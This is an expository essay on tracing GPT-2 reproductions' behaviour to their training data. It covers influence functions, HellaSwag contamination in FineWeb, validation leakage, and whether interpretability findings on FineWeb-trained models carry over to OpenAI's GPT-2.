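In a 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxic language in a model with Pythia-160M's architecture, trained on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. When they instead penalised 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. As in Rathi and Radford's study, targeting tokens worked better than removing whole documents.

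Matlin and colleagues don't consider this a complete success by their own standard. The larger models in the study trained on the same OpenWebText tokens as the small one, so it is unclear whether the rule would work on another corpus. It is also unclear whether the rule would beat a simple token classifier after accounting for the compute needed to calculate the influence scores.

This is a good standard for choosing training data, and including the cost of discovery closes a loophole, but it is less suitable for judging an explanation. When Chen and colleagues added text that favours induction heads, the models did about as well as before on Wikipedia text and factual questions. A developer would have little reason to use that text, but the retraining runs still give good evidence about how the heads form, which is what an interpretability researcher wants to know. Matlin and colleagues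 allow for this by listing the mechanism and the usefulness of the data as separate questions.

Tracing the head in Pythia-160M took about as much computing time as four full llm.c runs. A simpler method would be to compress each training sequence with an ordinary file compressor and pick the ones that shrink the most, since repetitive text compresses well. This takes almost no computing time, so the time saved could be used for four more retraining runs. If removing those sequences delayed induction heads as much as removing the ones with the highest influence, there would be little reason to use influence functions for this question.

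## Had the model already seen the test?

A test should show what a model does with text it hasn't read. The training text of a FineWeb reproduction is public, so anyone can check whether it contained the test. HellaSwag is a good benchmark to start with because people who retrain GPT-2 often report scores on it, part of it comes from public web pages, and Hugging Face used it to choose FineWeb's filters.

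Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a passage and four possible endings. The evaluation program computes the average log-probability per token of each ending $e$ after the context $c$, and picks the ending with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{t} \log p(e_t \mid c, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, the passages come from WikiHow's how-to articles and from captions for videos in the ActivityNet dataset. The report's scores for the two parts imply that about two thirds of the questions come from WikiHow.

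A test like this can leak into a model in four ways.

- Verbatim copy: a training page contains the question and its endings, perhaps because someone posted the benchmark file.
- Near copy: a page contains the question in other words, another format or another language.
- Source page: the training text includes the WikiHow article that the question came from.
- Tuned corpus: no page contains the question, but developers chose the training text partly by its effect on the benchmark score.

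Source pages matter more for HellaSwag than for most tests. A language model wrote the false endings, so the source page contains only the true one. A model trained on that page was therefore trained to predict the right answer, even if the test itself was not in its training data.

### Searching for shared phrases

The usual way to find copies is an n-gram overlap check, which lists every run of $n$ words in the test and flags any training document that contains one of them.

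The question "Which of the following is the capital of Poland?" has nine words and therefore two 8-grams, "Which of the following is the capital of" and "of the following is the capital of Poland". A quiz page that asks the same question about Estonia contains the first 8-gram, so the check flags it even though it never mentions Poland, which is a false positive. Another page has "Q. What is Poland's capital city? A. Warsaw". This page states the answer but shares no 8-gram with the question, so the check misses it, which is a false negative.

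A larger $n$ produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Many researchers use 13-grams, but the nine-word question has no 13-gram unless the program also includes the answer choices.

Several recent projects add steps to reduce false positives:

- In *MixtureVitae* (2025), the researchers first remove common words such as "the", filter out exam instructions, and ignore any 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training questions.
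- In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the researchers ignore phrases that occur more than 10,000 times in the corpus. By their own inspection, phrases above about 300 occurrences are mostly ordinary language, so they chose a cautious limit.
- The team in *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives rare 8-grams more weight than common ones, and requires a closer match for short questions.
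- For the 135-million-parameter model in *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a 13-gram match only counts if the two texts also share a long enough sequence of tokens in the same order, with gaps allowed. The last stage of this check removed 23 training examples, 6 of which matched HellaSwag.

None of these steps helps much with paraphrases. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) adds that a search for shared text can also miss translated questions. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built an index over FineWeb-Edu whose fuzzy search should find near copies in English with small changes of spelling, but it could still miss a complete rewording.

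### OpenAI's check of WebText

Radford and colleagues checked GPT-2's training data, WebText, for overlap with the test sets of common language-modelling benchmarks. They reduced all the text to lower-case words and numbers, then stored WebText's 8-grams (eight-word sequences) in Bloom filters, compact tables that show whether a phrase belongs to a set. The filters wrongly reported a match at most once in 100 million lookups. On average, 3.2% of the test sets' 8-grams also occurred in WebText, while 5.9% occurred in the benchmarks' own training sets.

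They also looked at what the overlap did to some of GPT-2's results.

| Test | Overlap with WebText | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | 1.2% on average | Accuracy falls from 63.2% to 62.9% without the overlapping passages |
| Winograd schemas (decide what a pronoun refers to) | 10 of 273 questions | 2 matches were spurious, and only 1 question appeared with its answer |
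| CoQA (answer questions about a text) | About 15% of the news articles | F1 about 3 points higher on those articles |

The effects are small, but percentages like 3.2% are hard to interpret because they include common phrases. The result for CoQA is more informative. WebText contained the source articles but not the questions, which came out after OpenAI had collected its links.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this check because it requires every 8-gram in WebText or the Bloom filters built from them. OpenAI could have published the filters without publishing the text. OpenWebText can only be used to estimate the average overlap. WebText has no links from after December 2017, so it can't contain newer tests such as HellaSwag, which appeared in 2019, though it may contain some of the WikiHow articles used to build HellaSwag.

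### How much of HellaSwag is in FineWeb?

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have removed benchmark text from FineWeb. Neither the paper by Penedo and colleagues nor the dataset card lists this as a processing step, and the released script doesn't do it. Users can remove the text themselves with a tool in Hugging Face's processing library.

FineWeb's curly-bracket rule probably removes some verbatim copies of benchmarks by accident, because benchmark files are often in JSON, which puts every record in curly brackets. The rule would remove a copy of the HellaSwag file but keep a WikiHow article written in ordinary prose.

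*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) used that tool to remove every FineWeb document that shared a 13-gram with any of nine English benchmarks, which was 0.16% of documents. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens of either the original or the cleaned text. HellaSwag accuracy was 59.3% with the original text and 58.9% with the cleaned text. Some other scores changed more. Accuracy on ARC's easier questions fell from 58.8% to 57.0%, but OpenBookQA accuracy rose from 35.6% to 37.4%. Since removing test questions shouldn't improve a score, changes of this size are probably mostly chance.

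Other studies counted the overlap without retraining on FineWeb. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports 10-gram matches in FineWeb-Edu, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports 13-gram matches, and *FLUX* (2026) covers a different web corpus. *Gaperon* searched the training data of OLMo-2, the successor to the OLMo models, for the last sentence of each WikiHow question's context followed by the true ending.

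| Corpus | Match | Result for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, high-quality part (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*) | Any 10-gram | About 250 documents per billion tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu (*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*) | Any 13-gram | 45 questions |
| FLUX (*FLUX*) | Exact or nearly exact phrases | 73 documents in about 60 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2's training data (*Gaperon*) | Last sentence and true ending | 19% of WikiHow questions |

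These numbers can't be compared directly. Across all benchmarks, the FLUX check flagged about 4 documents per million, while the 13-gram check flagged 1,600 per million in FineWeb. FLUX may be somewhat cleaner, but most of the 400-fold difference probably comes from what each check counts as a match. A contamination rate means little without the $n$-gram length, the list of benchmarks and the rules for common phrases.

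If a model scores lower when the overlapping questions are removed, that isn't enough to show that it benefited from reading them. OLMo-2's smallest model scored 76.7% on the WikiHow questions with a match in its data and 72.4% on all WikiHow questions. But most of the other models in *Gaperon* also did better on the matched questions, by 1 to 3 points. Those questions may be easier, or the other models may have read the same articles. Comparing several models helps to separate these explanations only if we know that some of them hadn't read the articles.

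FineWeb-Edu's classifier could make the problem worse. The Gaperon team hid 35 exam-style questions, with their answers, among 99,965 FineWeb documents and found that the classifier consistently ranked them high. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 8% of FineWeb, so a page that always passes becomes about 12 times as common. However, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports almost the same match rate in the high-quality and low-quality parts of FineWeb-Edu, at 841 and 814 documents per billion tokens. The classifier may favour complete exam questions, while most matches in real web text are ordinary passages.

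### How far does a leaked question raise the score?

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), using models very similar to the GPT-2 reproductions discussed here. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu using llm.c, and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, at random positions in the training data. They held out 10,000 other questions for comparison and removed near-duplicate questions, which every benchmark contained.

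The smallest model, trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, gave these results:

| Times each question appeared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% |
| 4 | 48.1% |
| 12 | 56.9% |
| 32 | 80.7% |
| 144 | 96.5% |

More training text weakened the effect. For a model of this size, 12 appearances raised accuracy by 18 points after about 5 billion tokens but made no clear difference after 37 billion. In another run, the team inserted the questions only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After 12.5 billion more tokens of clean text, accuracy was no higher even on questions that had appeared 144 times. The llm.c run of May 2024 stopped at 10 billion tokens, so any effect had less time to fade. Questions spread through the whole run also have a stronger effect than ones seen only early on.

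A simple product gives the effect on a benchmark score. If a share $c$ of the questions leaked, and leaking raises accuracy on those questions by $g$ points, the score rises by

$$\Delta = c \times g$$

HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so 45 leaked ones make $c = 0.45\%$. Bordt and colleagues found a gain of about 5 points on questions that had appeared four times, after 7 billion tokens. The same gain on the 45 leaked questions would raise the overall score by about 0.02 points. If 13% of the questions had leaked, as the word-for-word search of OLMo-2's data suggests, the score would rise by about 0.65 points.

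For a reproduction trained on a small sample of FineWeb, the true share is likely to be much closer to the low figure. The 10-billion-token sample contains about one in 1,500 of FineWeb's tokens. If a WikiHow article has copies in 20 snapshots, the sample has about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. The corresponding FineWeb-Edu sample contains one in 130 of that corpus's tokens, so if all 20 copies pass the classifier, the chance is about 14%. Copies on other websites would raise both chances.

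GPT-2 small and its reproductions score around 30% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is nearly half a point. A leak of the size found in FineWeb-Edu wouldn't change any comparison, but a leak of 0.65 points could explain much of a reported improvement. For a close comparison, the safest approach is to search the exact training sample and report the score with and without the matched questions.

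### A corpus chosen with the benchmark's help

Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face chose FineWeb's filters, including the ones from C4, partly by how well models trained on the filtered data scored on HellaSwag. An overlap search can't detect this influence. The team used only 1,000 questions from each large benchmark, though, so about nine tenths of HellaSwag probably didn't affect these choices.

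Comparing results on the 1,000 questions with results on the other 9,000 gives a partial test. If the filters fit only the 1,000, a FineWeb model's advantage should disappear on the rest. I expect it to remain, because the team made a few broad choices, such as dropping pages full of short lines, and these can't teach a model the answers to particular questions. They can make the corpus more like WikiHow, with complete sentences and few menus, which would help on all 10,000 questions.

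The model can then really finish such passages, but HellaSwag scores overstate how much better FineWeb is for other purposes. A fairer comparison of corpora would use a test that played no part in choosing the filters, such as LAMBADA. The problem mostly disappears when the models being compared were trained on the same FineWeb sample, because both benefit from the same filtering choices.

### The same page in training and validation text

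Leakage also affects validation loss on FineWeb, because the corpus keeps copies of the same page from different snapshots. A recipe page crawled in 2018 and again in 2021 can appear twice in a random sample, once in the validation shard and once in a training shard.

The risk depends on how many copies a page has in the whole corpus and how much of the corpus the model reads. With $k$ copies, a model that reads $T$ tokens from a corpus of $N$ tokens has roughly this chance of reading another copy of a validation page:

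$$P \approx 1 - e^{-(k-1)T/N}$$

| Copies of the page in the corpus | FineWeb, 0.8 billion tokens read | FineWeb, 9.9 billion | FineWeb-Edu, 9.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 96 | 0.5% | 6% | 52% |

Pages with many copies are more likely to appear in a random sample, so a leak of around 1% seems plausible for an llm.c run on FineWeb. It could be ten times higher for build-nanogpt, which uses FineWeb-Edu.

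Suppose that training on a copy of a validation page lowers the model's loss on that page by 0.1. If 1.2% of the validation text has leaked, the overall loss falls by 0.0012, slightly less than the variation of 0.0015 between repeated speedruns. At 6%, it would fall by only 0.006. The 0.1 is a guess, and it may be too high for a page that a small model read once, thousands of steps earlier.

The leak probably has little effect on the 3.28 target. It slightly favours runs trained on more text, so if anything it makes the target harder to reach for a speedrun model trained on 0.8 billion tokens. Two records that use the same training tokens have the same leak and can be compared directly.

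Anyone with the original sample could measure the effect:

1. Trace each validation document to its FineWeb record and look for the same web address in the training sample.
2. Use MinHash to find matching text under other addresses. The validation shard has only about 150,000 documents, so it's cheap to compare every candidate pair in full.
3. Compute the validation loss with and without the matched documents.
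4. Train another model without the matching training pages and compare the two models on the matched validation documents alone.

The last step is needed because pages that stay online for years may be easier to predict.

Validation text from a newer snapshot can still overlap with the training data, because Common Crawl returns to old pages. The Gaperon team tested its models on 1,000 documents from a newer FineWeb-Edu snapshot and wrongly stated that this ruled out overlap. The mistake hardly matters in that case, because the test measured whether three Latin words made the model switch from English to French or German, and having read the English page before wouldn't explain a switch.

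### Prompts and text for interpretability

The same question applies to the sentences that researchers use to study a model's internal parts. The effect of exposure depends on the claim.

A test prompt that was new to OpenAI's GPT-2 may be in the training data of a FineWeb reproduction. Papers and tutorials have reprinted prompts like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" since the circuit for this kind of sentence became well known in 2022. GPT-2's training text is older than those pages, but FineWeb's crawls run to 2024 or later and may include them.

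If the model has memorised the whole sentence, it could produce "Mary" without comparing the two names. Heads found on that prompt might then be part of a recall mechanism. The remedy is to generate hundreds of prompts with unusual pairs of names, such as Zielinska and Oduya, and check that the pairs don't occur in the training sample. If the same heads matter for the new names, memorising the old prompt can't explain their role. The model may still have learned the phrase "gave a book to" from a tutorial, but it has to take the right name from the current sentence.

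For simple facts, exposure is what the researcher wants to study, since we wouldn't expect GPT-2 to know that the capital of Poland is Warsaw without having read it. Exposure becomes a problem for claims about reasoning. Given "The capital of the country where Chopin was born is", a model might first find Poland and then Warsaw, or it might have read a page that links Chopin to Warsaw directly. A researcher who claims to have found the two-step mechanism should search the training text for pages that mention both Chopin and Warsaw. There will be many, so a better test would be to insert facts about invented people and towns into the training text on separate pages.

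A probe's test sentences may have been in the model's training data, or the probe's own training set may contain near copies of them. The second problem is usually worse, because the probe can score well by matching the copies. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions in every common benchmark they examined, so splitting a benchmark at random doesn't reliably prevent this. The model's exposure matters when it memorised a page that contained the label. A film review on the web may end with "9/10", and a model that has memorised the page could encode that score in its activations before the score appears in the text. A sentiment probe would then detect the memorised rating as well as the tone of the review.

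With SAEs, there are two training sets to check, the model's and the SAE's. If the test text contains pages from the SAE's training text, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the SAE works on new text. If only the model was trained on those pages, the test is still fair for the SAE, but it shows how the SAE performs on text familiar to the model. Familiar text can be the right choice. For example, estimating how often a feature was active on the model's training text requires a random sample of that text with nothing excluded.

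| Claim | Does earlier exposure undermine it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| These heads help the model recall that Warsaw is the capital | No | Nothing |
| These heads pick out the right name in any such sentence | Yes, if the evidence is a few published prompts | Use new pairs of names |
| The model combines two facts | Yes, if a page links them directly | Insert invented facts separately |
| This probe works on new text | Yes, if its training and test sentences overlap, or if the model has read the labels | Remove near-duplicates and check the source pages |
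| This SAE reconstructs new text well | Yes, if the SAE or the model has read the text | Use text that neither has read |
| This feature is active on 0.04% of the training tokens | No | Sample the training text at random |

The llm.c reproduction was trained on less than a thousandth of FineWeb, which leaves plenty of text for such tests. A researcher can take documents from the rest and discard any that share a web address or much of their text with the training sample. An SAE's developer would also have to publish the data used to train the SAE. Otherwise, outsiders could exclude only the model's training data.

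If a test is hard to replace, retraining can show whether exposure to it matters. Following Bordt and colleagues, one could insert 1,000 name prompts with their answers 12 times each into the FineWeb sample and train a model on it for 20 dollars. One could then repeat the patching experiment on those prompts and on 1,000 new ones. If the same heads matter equally for both sets, a few stray copies in the original training text are unlikely to have affected the result.

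## Do findings on a FineWeb-trained model hold for OpenAI's GPT-2?

General findings probably hold for GPT-2, for example that a model of this size forms heads that copy names. Findings about a particular neuron, head or feature usually don't, because these differ even between models trained on the same text from different random initial weights. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would be to look for GPT-2's known circuits in a model trained on FineWeb.

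### What differs, and which tools still run

The llm.c and build-nanogpt models have the same design as GPT-2 small, but almost everything about their training differs. OpenAI stopped collecting links in December 2017, while FineWeb's crawls run to 2024 or later, so only the reproductions' training data can mention COVID-19. The amount of text also differs, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. According to *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, the page for a model that a Hugging Face user trained on 7.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens. That would be about ten passes through WebText, but the page gives no source for the token count.

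OpenAI never released its training code, so its optimiser settings are also unknown. Reproductions use AdamW, but their settings vary a lot. For example, the peak learning rate was 0.0006 for that model and 0.002 for the llm.c run in *Model Card for gpt2-124M-edu-fineweb-10B*.

Speedrun models also change the design, in ways that affect interpretability:

- Rotary positions: GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Speedrun models instead rotate the vectors that attention heads compare, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens.
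- Squared ReLU: each neuron outputs $\max(0,x)^2$, where GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU.
- Value embeddings: some attention layers receive extra information about each token's identity directly. A head could copy "Mary" from there, and a researcher who patched only the usual activations would miss it.
- Skip connections: some early activations jump straight to later layers, so replacing the output of a layer in between doesn't block every path.

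One change in the 2025 speedrun records lets every token mix in a little of the token before it, about 7% on average. Previous-token heads normally do this as the first half of an induction circuit, so a speedrun model might copy repeated phrases with few or no such heads.

The table ranks the reproductions from most to least similar to GPT-2. Design counts more than training corpus in this ranking because software for studying GPT-2 depends on the model's design.

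| Model | Design | Training text | Work needed to use GPT-2 software |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT's default run | GPT-2's | OpenWebText | Convert the file |
| llm.c, build-nanogpt | GPT-2's | FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu | Convert the file |
| nanochat | Modernised, with its own tokenizer | FineWeb-Edu, later ClimbMix | Write an adapter and new prompts |
| Recent speedrun models | Heavily changed | FineWeb | Write an adapter for each version |

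Karpathy's older *nanoGPT* code can load OpenAI's weights, which is good evidence that the designs match. In *gpt2-124m-ckpt*, Zhang (2026) loaded OpenAI's weights into the code for his own reproduction and found that its outputs agreed with the official ones to within 0.00007. His model belongs beside the llm.c models in the ranking, but he trained it on DCLM, a different web corpus.

Nanochat ranks lower even though it beats GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565, since models with equal scores can still differ internally. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements behind nanochat's result came from the speedrun.

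Even a simple conversion can cause problems. The *gpt2-124m-fineweb* model has 50,304 vocabulary entries, 47 more than GPT-2, to suit the graphics processor, and some software will reject the extra rows. The example code on the model's page loads a version the developer fine-tuned on 60,543 conversations. To study what the model learned from FineWeb-Edu, researchers need the pretrained weights instead.

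GPT-2's ready-made SAEs are even easier to misuse, because they run without an error on any model with 768-number activations. Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied them to DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model initialized from half of GPT-2's layers. Their correlation-based measure of how well features carried over was about 0.53 in the middle and late layers when they matched layers by relative depth, but 0.09 when they compared layer 5 with layer 5. A reproduction doesn't start from any of GPT-2's layers, so it needs new SAEs and new labels for their features.

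### Comparing scores

Two of the model pages compare a reproduction with GPT-2. Each describes a single run that nobody has reviewed. All scores except the perplexities are percentages.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu model | GPT-2, same page | Zhang's DCLM model | GPT-2, same page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 29.7 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| ARC, easier questions | 45.4 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.3 | 22.4 | 22.7 | 22.5 |
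| LAMBADA | 23.2 | 32.6 | – | – |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | – | – | 34.4 | 25.4 |

GPT-2's HellaSwag score differs by almost five points between the two pages, more than either reproduction differs from GPT-2. OpenAI reported a WikiText-103 perplexity of 37.5 for the small model, while Zhang measured 25.4 for the same weights, probably because the two evaluations prepared or counted the text differently. Scores are therefore only safe to compare when they come from the same evaluation program. Zhang ran the same evaluation on both models. The FineWeb-Edu comparison may not have done so, since most of that page's GPT-2 figures have fewer decimal places than the new model's and could come from another source.

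For the same reason, the llm.c model's HellaSwag score of 32.6% can't go in the table. The test prompts contained ten solved examples, and the page has no GPT-2 score for comparison.

The largest difference is on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels. The *gpt2-124m-fineweb* page attributes the 9-point loss to FineWeb-Edu, which it describes as containing almost no fiction. The loss is much too large to be sampling error from the 5,153 passages, and the explanation is plausible. But the model may also have read far less text than GPT-2, and fine-tuning it on instructions and answers raised its score to 25.7%, so lack of fiction may not be the whole cause. To test this, one could train the same model on FineWeb-Edu, on ordinary FineWeb, and on FineWeb-Edu with some novels added. At the reported 6 dollars a run, three seeds of each would cost 54 dollars.

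The same developer claims a real advantage on the easier ARC questions, but bases the claim on the fine-tuned model, which scored 48.2%. OpenAI's GPT-2 had no such fine-tuning. The pretrained model is only 1.6 points ahead of GPT-2, a gap that could easily be chance with 2,376 questions.

Loss on web text favours whichever model trained on similar text. On FineWeb-Edu's validation text, the reproduction's loss is 3.08, compared with about 3.29 for GPT-2. On WikiText, GPT-2's loss is about 0.30 lower than that of Zhang's model, after converting from perplexities. Zhang attributes this to the difference between DCLM and WebText. That is probably part of the explanation, though a little odd, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia from WebText.

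### Do the same parts form again?

If two models trained on identical text have different parts, a model trained on FineWeb is unlikely to match GPT-2 part by part. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how much neurons differ between models trained on the same text. They recorded the activity of every neuron on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 small models, which Stanford researchers had trained on OpenWebText from different random weights.

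For neuron $i$ in one model, they found the neuron $j$ in each other model $m$ whose activity correlated with it most closely. A high correlation could arise by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons, $\bar\rho$:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

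$M$ is the set of the four other models. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the random mixtures average 0.2, its score is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5. Only 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small (about 1,500 of 36,864) and 1.23% of those in GPT-2 medium met this threshold.

The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter on its own and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to places in Canada or Japan, or raised the probability of a year coming next. These neurons seem useful for predicting almost any English text, so they are good candidates for recurring in a FineWeb model too.

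Some findings would probably not hold for a model with a different design. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text. In recent speedrun models, each head has a built-in gate that can switch it off, so such neurons are less necessary.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the same five models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold used. At three quarters of training, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

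Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, while switching off all the others, about 94% of the neurons, changed them very little. This is surprising, and the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

Attention heads recur more often, but more so in some layers than in others. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many small models, including five of GPT-2 small's size on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. They compared each head's attention patterns on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another model, and kept the best match. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

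Bali and colleagues found that the least stable layer in their deeper models was between 40% and 80% of the way up. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name in "Mary and John" sentences, are in that range. The researchers conclude that a circuit reported from a single model could be an accident of that training run.

They also found that training with AdamW made heads more consistent than training with Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, with almost no change in perplexity. This helps when comparing reproductions with each other, but it doesn't bring them closer to GPT-2. The residual stream, the sum to which all heads and MLPs add their outputs, was more stable than the heads. Models may therefore arrive at similar information through different heads.

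### When are two circuits the same?

Much of the disagreement about whether circuits recur across models comes from different definitions of "the same circuit". In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond: they can do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to the same kinds of parts, or occupy the same region of weight space.

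Trott tested the timing and position of previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds of each. The heads formed after roughly 2 billion tokens in almost every model, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. An llm.c run reaches 2 billion tokens at around step 4,000, so that would be a reasonable place to look for them in a FineWeb model.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) mapped the circuit that OpenAI's GPT-2 small uses for "Mary and John" sentences. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters kept the same overall procedure for this task during training, even when the heads carrying it out changed. That is encouraging for FineWeb reproductions, but all the models in the study came from one family.

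A circuit found in GPT-2 may be missing from a similar model, as DistilGPT-2 shows. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that it picked the right one of two names in only 35.2% of prompts, which is worse than chance. But it could still complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and it kept 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on such sentences. A head in layer 4 made the comparison that a layer 9 head makes in GPT-2. The name circuit probably disappeared because DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, so this result is more relevant to models with a changed design than to a 12-layer llm.c model.

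Anyone who runs the name test on a reproduction should also run it on GPT-2 with the same prompts. GPT-2 small scored 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) and 94.8% in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's test. A FineWeb model that scored 80% could look normal compared with the first figure or badly damaged compared with the second.

### Text that activates a feature is not its source

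Running FineWeb text through OpenAI's GPT-2 can show which passages activate a feature most strongly, but not where the feature came from. Suppose a feature fires most strongly on a 2021 page about COVID-19 vaccines. GPT-2 is from 2019, so it can't have learned anything from that page. The feature may have come from older pages about flu or measles.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to medical text such as PubMed abstracts. The abstracts came from the Pile, which they used to measure the neuron's activity, while the models had trained on OpenWebText. The neuron is evidence that OpenWebText contains enough medical writing for a model to learn to distinguish it from other text, but these abstracts played no part in its training.

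An SAE has its own training data, which may differ from the model's. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained its GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, in pieces of at most 128 tokens. If a researcher runs FineWeb through them, the model learned from WebText, the SAE learned from OpenWebText, and the examples come from FineWeb. OpenWebText may explain why the SAE has a feature for a topic, and WebText may explain why the model represents that topic, but FineWeb explains neither.

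The mistake is harder to notice when the model did train on FineWeb. The llm.c model trained on less than a thousandth of the corpus, so a page picked at random from FineWeb almost certainly wasn't in its training data. Even if the page was included, it may have appeared after the feature had formed. Finding the feature's source requires searching the exact sample used for training, and then using attribution or retraining.

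FineWeb is still a good text for comparing models. A researcher could run the same million FineWeb tokens through GPT-2 and a reproduction, find pairs of features that fire on the same tokens, and trace the reproduction's feature to its training text. This would give a reasonable guess about what kind of text GPT-2 learned the matching feature from.

### Which model is the better one to study?

One view is that a reproduction is the better model to study. GPT-2 small is one result of a random training process, and being well known doesn't make it more typical than a reproduction. Researchers can also trace a reproduction's behaviour to its training text and test the link by retraining, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-2.

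The opposing view is that a reproduction is a different model, so its training data explains nothing about the circuits published for GPT-2. Those circuits consist of particular heads whose weights were not trained on FineWeb. The results on neurons give this view some support. If about 95% of neurons have no close counterpart in a model trained on the same corpus, a model trained on a different corpus is unlikely to match more of them.

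The second view is right that no search of FineWeb can show which page taught GPT-2 a particular fact. But it goes too far in saying that a reproduction "explains nothing", because a reproduction can show that something isn't necessary. Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 needed program code to form induction heads. If a model of the same design forms them just as quickly on text with almost no code, the claim is probably wrong for GPT-2 too, unless something about OpenAI's training was unusual.

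Results in the other direction are weaker evidence about GPT-2. If removing recipes delayed induction heads in a FineWeb model, recipes would have helped that model, but GPT-2 might have learned to copy from sports tables. Some results still lead to predictions that researchers can test on GPT-2 itself. For example, if reproductions represented only very common facts in a simple, linear way, researchers could test whether GPT-2 does the same for facts common in OpenWebText.

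How much the dispute matters depends on how much the corpus changes a circuit compared with how much the random seed does. To measure this, one could train six models on 9 billion tokens of FineWeb and six on the same amount of OpenWebText, with the same code and settings, for about 240 dollars. One could then run all twelve models and OpenAI's GPT-2 on the same 1,000 name prompts and patch all 144 heads in each.

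If the FineWeb and OpenWebText models differed no more between groups than within them, the choice of corpus would matter little for this circuit. If GPT-2 also fell within that range of variation, a FineWeb reproduction would be a reasonable substitute for GPT-2 in studying how such circuits form. If the two groups clearly differed, an OpenWebText reproduction would be the safer choice for studying GPT-2.
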